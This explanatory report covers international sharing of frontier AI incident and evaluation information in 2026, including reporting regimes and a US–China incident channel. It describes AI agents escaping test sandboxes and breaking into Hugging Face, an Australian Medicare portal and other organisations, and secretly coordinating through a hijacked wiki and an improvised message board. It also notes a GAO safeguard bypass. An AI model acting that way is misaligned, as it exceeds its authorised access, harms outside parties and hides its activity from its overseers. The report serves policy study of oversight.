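# International sharing of information on frontier AI incidents and evaluations

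## What is shared, who shares it, and why agreement is difficult

International sharing of information on frontier AI means that governments and AI companies tell one another about dangerous events involving advanced AI systems and the results of tests on those systems. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running code, browsing websites and operating other software. Developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

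The subject became pressing in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that, in the months before September, AI agents broke out of testing environments, infiltrated outside companies and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to the Australian government, but OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, held the information about what the agent had done there. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to pass it on, then sent an email to a general public inbox.

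Few established arrangements exist for sharing such knowledge between countries, or even between companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks promoting information sharing, including about incidents, second in importance among its topics and sixth in cost-effectiveness. According to the agenda, organisations currently learn about failures and attack patterns mostly on their own and share the lessons irregularly or not at all.

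### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 paper, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, explains how they differ. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

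Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The participants aim to learn together and prevent harm, so they share information even when nothing has gone wrong, and each group can both provide and receive it. For example, a developer might brief a government agency on early findings from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Participation is voluntary, so the exchange depends on trust.

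Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event within a set period after it happens. The information goes one way, usually from a company to a regulator, and usually because the law requires it. Its purpose is oversight, so the threshold, the condition an event must meet before a report is due, is especially important.

Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, and forensic consultants or government agencies join in serious cases.

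A single incident can lead to response, reporting and sharing. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers test them) and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers publish AI models. The response was to stop the agents. OpenAI also reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office, and later shared information by publishing a technical account that other developers could learn from.

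The Forum insists on the distinction because companies will say less in a sharing forum if speaking openly there triggers a legal duty to report, and because receiving reports does not give a regulator the staff to act on them. It would also leave most near misses to voluntary channels, since a broad duty could bury serious cases under trivial ones. GovAI, a research organisation, instead recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is the Hugging Face attack, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow duties because they would have to file the extra reports, but their concern about trivial reports is fair. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that California's threshold is too high, though it does not show how much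 lower the threshold should be.

A warning to a government or another affected party is usually called notification. Notification between governments does not fit neatly into any of the Forum's categories. Like a report, it follows a particular event and needs a threshold. But because no higher authority can punish a government for staying silent, it depends, like sharing, on trust and the expectation of getting something back.

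### Incidents and evaluations

The two main kinds of information are incident reports and evaluation results. An incident report describes an event, and much of its value depends on how quickly it arrives. An evaluation result comes from a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It is seldom as urgent, but it reveals the model's abilities and often how the testers examined them.

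Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its authorised limits. Each law or agreement narrows this definition differently. In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) gave a detailed version in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not imply a system beyond human ability. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight imposed by their operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hostile web page tricks an agent into stealing a file, the agencies count the theft as instructed,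 and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

This differs from the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and the event need not involve hacking. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment would qualify. The incident also need not harm any outsider. By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) define incidents mainly by harm that has already occurred. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same escape from a sandbox should be reported.

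The contents of an incident report are less contested. Sidhu and colleagues compared the frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. All cover when the incident began and ended, which systems were involved, what caused it and whom it harmed. They differ most on causes. The Commission at first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definite explanation to a final report. The OECD asks from the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether human error, misuse or overreliance played a part. The difference reflects an unsettled question about whether a report need only flag an event for investigators or must itself support a causal analysis.

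A developer's own policy gives a fair idea of what information about evaluations might be shared. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims to" inform the appropriate government authorities. The information "may" include the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the evaluation, any robustness tests and the plans for reducing the risk. The assessors gave this passage 50% for information sharing because such wording commits the company to very little.

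Test design is sensitive information. A developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer, and a hostile reader learns from them which abilities the testers consider dangerous. General testing methods are easier to exchange than the results for a particular model, and governments may well start by sharing those methods.

### Four routes

States can share information with each other. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China were setting up a direct channel through which each could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's account of his speech, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the two governments also intended to exchange good practice in testing models before release.

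Information can go directly from a developer to a state, including a foreign one, as it did when OpenAI emailed Australia. The company has since apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner rather than waiting to finish its internal investigation.

Developers can share information with each other. Under a voluntary agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members, a company that discovers a new jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) can warn its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness.

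In the remaining route, a developer reports to its home state (the state whose law governs it), which then informs a foreign state. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic took the first of these steps in 2026. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government. If the model had submitted forms on a Chinese ministry's website instead, the US government could have passed Anthropic's report on to China.

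The US–China channel will often need this two-leg route, because the governments do not run the models and the companies do. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, makes this the channel's most urgent problem: no US federal law obliges developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has said that they must disclose incidents immediately, but it is a task force and not a regulator. The October guidance from the three agencies asks developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI testing centre and the NSA, again voluntarily, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes. (The testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing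 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI.)

Many other countries have no legal right to the information either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Where duties exist, each company or public body must report only on what it controls, and nobody is required to combine reports from several developers. A fault common to many companies' models could therefore go unnoticed even if every company obeyed the law.

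### What the supplier risks

The Forum names legal liability among the fears that make companies hold back, since a frank account of a failure can help anyone who wants to sue over it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes safe harbours, which are legal promises that taking part in a reporting scheme will not itself create liability. The size of the legal risk is uncertain. Fischer and Presta think that developers mostly bear no responsibility when agents break out and hack, because the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access and an agent acting alone leaves no clear culprit. Their argument concerns only one American statute, and a developer reporting to a foreign government has to consider that country's law as well.

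Disclosure can also prompt regulators to investigate. After OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack at all. Other developers could conclude that a full report is better than a thin one, but they could also conclude that OpenAI would have had less trouble if it had said nothing.

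Sharing can also reveal trade secrets, because logs and descriptions of a test environment can expose how a company builds and trains its models. Google DeepMind's framework makes its disclosures subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Antitrust law is a further obstacle between competitors, since regular private exchanges among rivals can look like collusion. The Forum had to design legal and technical safeguards for both problems before its members would exchange information candidly.

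Some accurate information helps attackers do harm once it spreads, no matter who shares it. This is usually called an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions safety tools and resources that the Forum wants to share but considers too sensitive to publish for this reason.

States also worry that disclosing an incident could help their rivals. A government that tells a rival that one of its AI agents broke into a foreign network reveals that its developers have an agent capable of doing so and that their controls failed. The rival might respond by speeding up its own programme and probing the same controls. In the speech that announced the US–China channel, Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

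### What the recipient needs

Recipients want information that arrives quickly, is accurate, and is detailed enough to act on. Speed matters more than it did with ordinary software. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, and they stressed the importance of access to useful evidence.

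Reporting quickly can conflict with reporting accurately. The Forum cautions that a deadline which assumes the analysis of causes is finished will produce premature and unreliable reports. OpenAI's conduct towards Australia shows the drawback of waiting, since a completed investigation was of little use to a government that did not yet know there was a breach to investigate. The Commission takes a short first report and a fuller one later, which eases the conflict considerably but helps less with the problem of detail.

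In spring 2026, for example, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four widely used AI platforms. In less than 12 hours on each, they got round the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO published that finding but withheld the prompts and methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

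An engineer at one of the four companies can learn from the public version that the safeguards can fail, but not how to reproduce the failure. With the exact prompts, she could reproduce it, find which safeguard failed and fix it. An attacker could use the same prompts to reproduce the failure on any model that had not yet been fixed. Readers also need a description of the method to judge the limits of a result. GAO, for example, agreed with Anthropic that its tests involved too few trials to compare the platforms.

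Friendly governments can use a secure channel to keep incident details from attackers. Between rivals, the recipient may be both defender and attacker, because a government that defends its own networks often has another service that breaks into foreign ones. The sender can leave out how an AI agent got in and list only the affected systems and the traces the agent left. That is enough for the recipient to check its own machines, but perhaps too little to stop the next intrusion.

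Whether a supplier will accept these risks, and keep accepting them after an embarrassing case, depends partly on domestic politics. In the United States, federal bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, and the accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no deadlines for reports and does not require developers to notify regulators. Such promises may last only as long as they suit the officials and executives who made them. One question, then, is which features of domestic politics make an arrangement last or fail. Another is what changes when firms rather than states supply the information. Treaties on dangerous technology have usually required states to report what they themselves know, but with frontier AI the first to know is often a private firm, which has shareholders, competitors and lawyers to consider.

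## How news of the 2026 agent incidents reached the governments and firms affected

A developer can be slow to notice what its agent has done or slow to tell the people affected. Better monitoring helps it notice sooner, while a legal deadline mostly makes it warn people sooner once it has noticed. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 both involved OpenAI. In one, the company warned the victim within about a day of realising what had happened, and in the other it took at least four weeks.

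### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident. By 8 July it had rebuilt the affected software and told its maker, JFrog, about a flaw in it. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and the company restarted its tests.

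Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI also failed to pass information along internally. A duty to report near misses, as GovAI recommends, might have made someone write up what the team saw in May, and that report might have reached the security leaders before July.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which was probably two to four days after the agents first got in. By the time of publication, the company had told law enforcement agencies and was advising its users to replace their access tokens. Its staff had used AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. They had to run an openly available model on their own machines because the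 commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data.

Hugging Face could not work out whose agents these were. It thought that someone might have jailbroken a commercial model or used an open one without safeguards, and it referred throughout to an attacker. For several days, law enforcement therefore had a report of an apparently deliberate attack, when the cause was another American company's test that had gone wrong. A government that found a rival's agents in its network would have good reason to suspect espionage. If the intrusion was an accident, a prompt message through something like the US–China channel might correct the mistake.

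OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face. The company connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. In this account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, heard that they had already been revoked, and only then learned that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face therefore supplied part of the explanation to OpenAI. It had known about the break-in for about a week by then, but it learned the cause from OpenAI.

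OpenAI (2026) called its statement of 21 July "preliminary findings". In an update on 28 July, it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services but gave no dates for the notices.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in May and everything OpenAI did after the break-in, including notifying others. The dates on which OpenAI discovered the break-in and notified others therefore come mainly from OpenAI itself, although Hugging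 Face's disclosure is consistent with them.

No American law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably falls outside all four.

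California officials agreed at a state hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Even if the state's law had applied, OpenAI would have sent its report to the governor's emergency services office and not to Hugging Face. The date of OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office is unknown.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is easier to follow from the recipient's side because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline.

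An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found out only after the Hugging Face attack, which prompted it to review its agents' past activity. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September.

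OpenAI first told someone in Australia about the breach by email, 83 days after it happened by Australian dates. (Counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email gives 84.) Detection took up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before sending the email.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff at Services Australia first saw it about 35 hours later, during a daily sweep of the public inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. That afternoon they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. They took the portal offline at 6 pm, more than five and a half days after OpenAI's warning arrived.

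The news also moved slowly inside the government. The offices of the prime minister and his deputy, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after someone in Gallagher's office asked whether Services Australia had involved it. Services Australia had planned to involve the institute the following week, but Gallagher's office wanted it done earlier because "we will get asked when they were advised". An email to the right agency might have shortened this delay by several days, but OpenAI had already taken four weeks before the email was sent.

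The documents also show an emerging disagreement over publicity. On 18 September Gallagher's staff read in the news that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas. The company was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed minor investigation. The staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. The recipient of a warning may therefore want to delay publication even if it complains that the warning came late.

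Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the Australian government. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI seems to have broken no reporting rule by waiting. It and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In October, officials were still considering whether the hack itself had broken Australian law.

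### The October hearing and Australia's response

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney after the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon admitted the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

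Kwon said that the situation was new and that the company had learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete. But the company had already done so in July, when it published preliminary findings about Hugging Face while the investigation was still running. By three weeks later, its security team had documented the Medicare breach.

Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could no longer keep it quiet, whereas nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known about the Medicare breach. A company that warned others only when it could no longer keep an incident secret would have acted in much the same way as OpenAI did.

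A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI may have left a breach with little apparent impact until later because of its workload. It was searching around 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day by early October, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The tabled documents record what happened in the Australian government, not what OpenAI's staff discussed in August, so they cannot show which explanation is right. It is also risky to generalise from two cases when hardly any of the notices to those 100 or more organisations have a public date.

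At the hearing, Kwon promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. The company was also extending its review of agents' tests back to November 2025. These were voluntary commitments, though Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report.

The Australian government moved towards such a duty on 10 November, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Albanese told reporters that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. He also promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

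The recommendation on reporting is weaker than Albanese's description of it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A government can accept that wording in full and still decide against a deadline. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because the government withheld the review's findings. Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate helped run the review, although their own handling of the warning was part of what it needed to examine. Until parliament passes a law, a developer that discovers a similar breach can choose whether to tell Australia.

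### Other incidents

Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest evaluation took place between 91 and 120 days before the announcement. Without a discovery date, it is unclear how much of that time passed before the breaches were discovered and how much passed between discovery and disclosure. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

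*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time and that none of these events triggered California's reporting law. Two competitors disclosed incidents within days of OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their own records, or made it easier to admit something they already knew.

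Google's case is the least documented. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life about the Medicare breach, mentions that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's tests went back to April.

The Google and Meta cases both arose in tests run by a contractor, Irregular. A contractor may see a breakout before the developer that hired it does. If the law requires only the developer to report, how soon a warning goes out depends on how quickly the contractor tells the developer.

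The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also published a report in August on agents acting on the live internet. In the other cases, companies supplied the information.

Outside researchers revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI had by then sent a report to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act may not cover this incident, however, because the agents caused no measurable harm and the law may not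 apply to models that a company has never released. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

### The delays compared

The table gives each delay in days from the start of the incident. A question mark stands for an unknown date.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
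| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face: about 13–15 July (2–4 days). OpenAI: alert on 19 July (8 days), link to Hugging Face on 20 July (9 days) | 20 or 21 July (9 or 10 days) | Hugging Face to law enforcement: by 16 July (at most 5 days). OpenAI to the EU AI Office: ? | Hugging Face: 16 July (5 days). OpenAI: 21 July (10 days). Full reports: 26 August (46 days) |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | Same email, as the victim was a government agency. Signals Directorate: 15 September (88 days). Prime minister's office: 19 September (92 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
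| OpenAI agents occupy a German wiki, spring | ? (OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before 5 September) | ? | European Commission: ? (it declined to give the date) | OpenAI's confirmation: 5 September |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations, from April | ? | ? | ? | 30 July (91–120 days after the earliest tests) |
| Google model enters three companies, May | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Meta model breaks out, date ? | ? | ? | ? | Within days of OpenAI's July announcement; exact date ? |

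Only the Hugging Face and Medicare rows allow a comparison between the time OpenAI took to detect an incident and the time it then took to report it. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. In the Medicare case, both delays were long, and a law could have shortened the second. An Australian 15-day limit like California's, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

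Such a limit would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. That period could easily have been longer, because only the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its old records. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a developer a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with duties that depend on a risk assessment, since a company can avoid having anything to report by assessing less carefully. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment. For incidents like the one in Australia, the equivalent would be a duty to monitor agents during tests and to search the records afterwards.

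## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Officials had first discussed one almost three years earlier. As of late November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working. Each country's summary of the September summit has one sentence about the channel. Most other public information about it comes from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

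### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times, which interviewed several former officials in May 2026, reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency line between the two capitals.

The follow-up talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned the conversation to US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

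The choice of delegates made this more likely. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the meeting a mismatch. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a fuller list for the Chinese side, which included technical agencies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the economic planning commission.

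Geopolitechs likens China's approach to the one it took in earlier climate talks with the United States, which also served to steady the wider relationship. Diplomats with that aim had good reason to raise chip controls, which were among the worst sources of friction, whereas the Americans had come for a specialised discussion of risk.

In their official statements, the US called the talks "candid and constructive", China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both signalled that they wanted to continue. But they issued no joint statement and announced no projects. The harsher account came out two years later and seems to describe the meeting from the American perspective.

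In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording covers only that decision and would still allow AI in, for example, an early-warning system. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already favoured the policy, so the diplomats had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. An incident channel is harder to sustain because each government has to keep sending messages even when it would rather stay quiet.

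Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. The new administration showed little interest, and for more than a year the two governments' dealings on AI centred on chips and computing power.

### The revival around Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown software flaws. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese institutions now knew an American company could find flaws in widely used software, but could not use the model to search their own systems. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva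 talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

American officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel but had not yet decided what form it should take.

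Trump was lukewarm, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a government-to-government dialogue on AI, but the White House had not yet formally announced one (South China Morning Post, 2026).

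Suspicion grew over the summer. After Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning AI talks, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the US wanted the talks because it feared losing the race. Asia Times (2026) reports that they cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month.

On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

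### The New York talks and what each side wanted

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) quotes him as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese readout mentioned AI but not the proposal. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported the day after the meeting that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

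China's Commerce Ministry later described He and Bessent as the two sides' leads. According to *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, the ministry called their talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. This arrangement avoided the mismatch of Geneva, since He and Bessent did similar jobs and were senior enough to make commitments. But both were economic officials, and it is unclear whether any AI or security specialists joined them. MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July that each delegation needed both senior officials and technical experts. They had also heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, which would have made the talks even more political.

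The Americans wanted information about dangerous events without limits on their own companies. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". A notification channel fitted both aims because it would not slow any developer down.

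China wanted steadier relations and fewer restrictions on its technology. On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI and not put up barriers against each other, according to a Chinese readout quoted in Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026). China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. In remarks reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the dialogue with the United States as compatible with this, calling it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone.

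Greer said the New York talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen. During the Beijing summit in May, Greer had also said they were not a major topic, according to Japan Today's *Trump says Xi is 'all business' as talks resume after Taiwan warning*.

The exclusion made a repeat of Geneva less likely. It also meant the US would not have to trade its main tool for slowing Chinese AI for safety promises that would be hard to verify. MacCarthy and Schonander favour the separation for a different reason. They think the talks should deal with narrow technical risks and neither side should use them to win concessions, so the US should not use them to make China restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

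No official has explained why China accepted the exclusion. In the wider negotiations, the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. These gains for China may have made it easier to postpone the issue of chips.

### The September texts compared

Each government published its own summary of the summit. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) at 11.29 pm Washington time on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its contents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, released the Chinese text the following afternoon, Beijing time. The business news site Yicai reprints it in full as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which lists AI seventh among eight agreed outcomes. The State Council, China's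 cabinet, also published an English version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American summary.

| Subject | US fact sheet | Chinese text | State Council's English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such line; uses "artificial intelligence" | Uses "AI" |
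| Dialogue | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue | Both sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Same as the Chinese text |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November this year | "in November 2026" |
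| Channel | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

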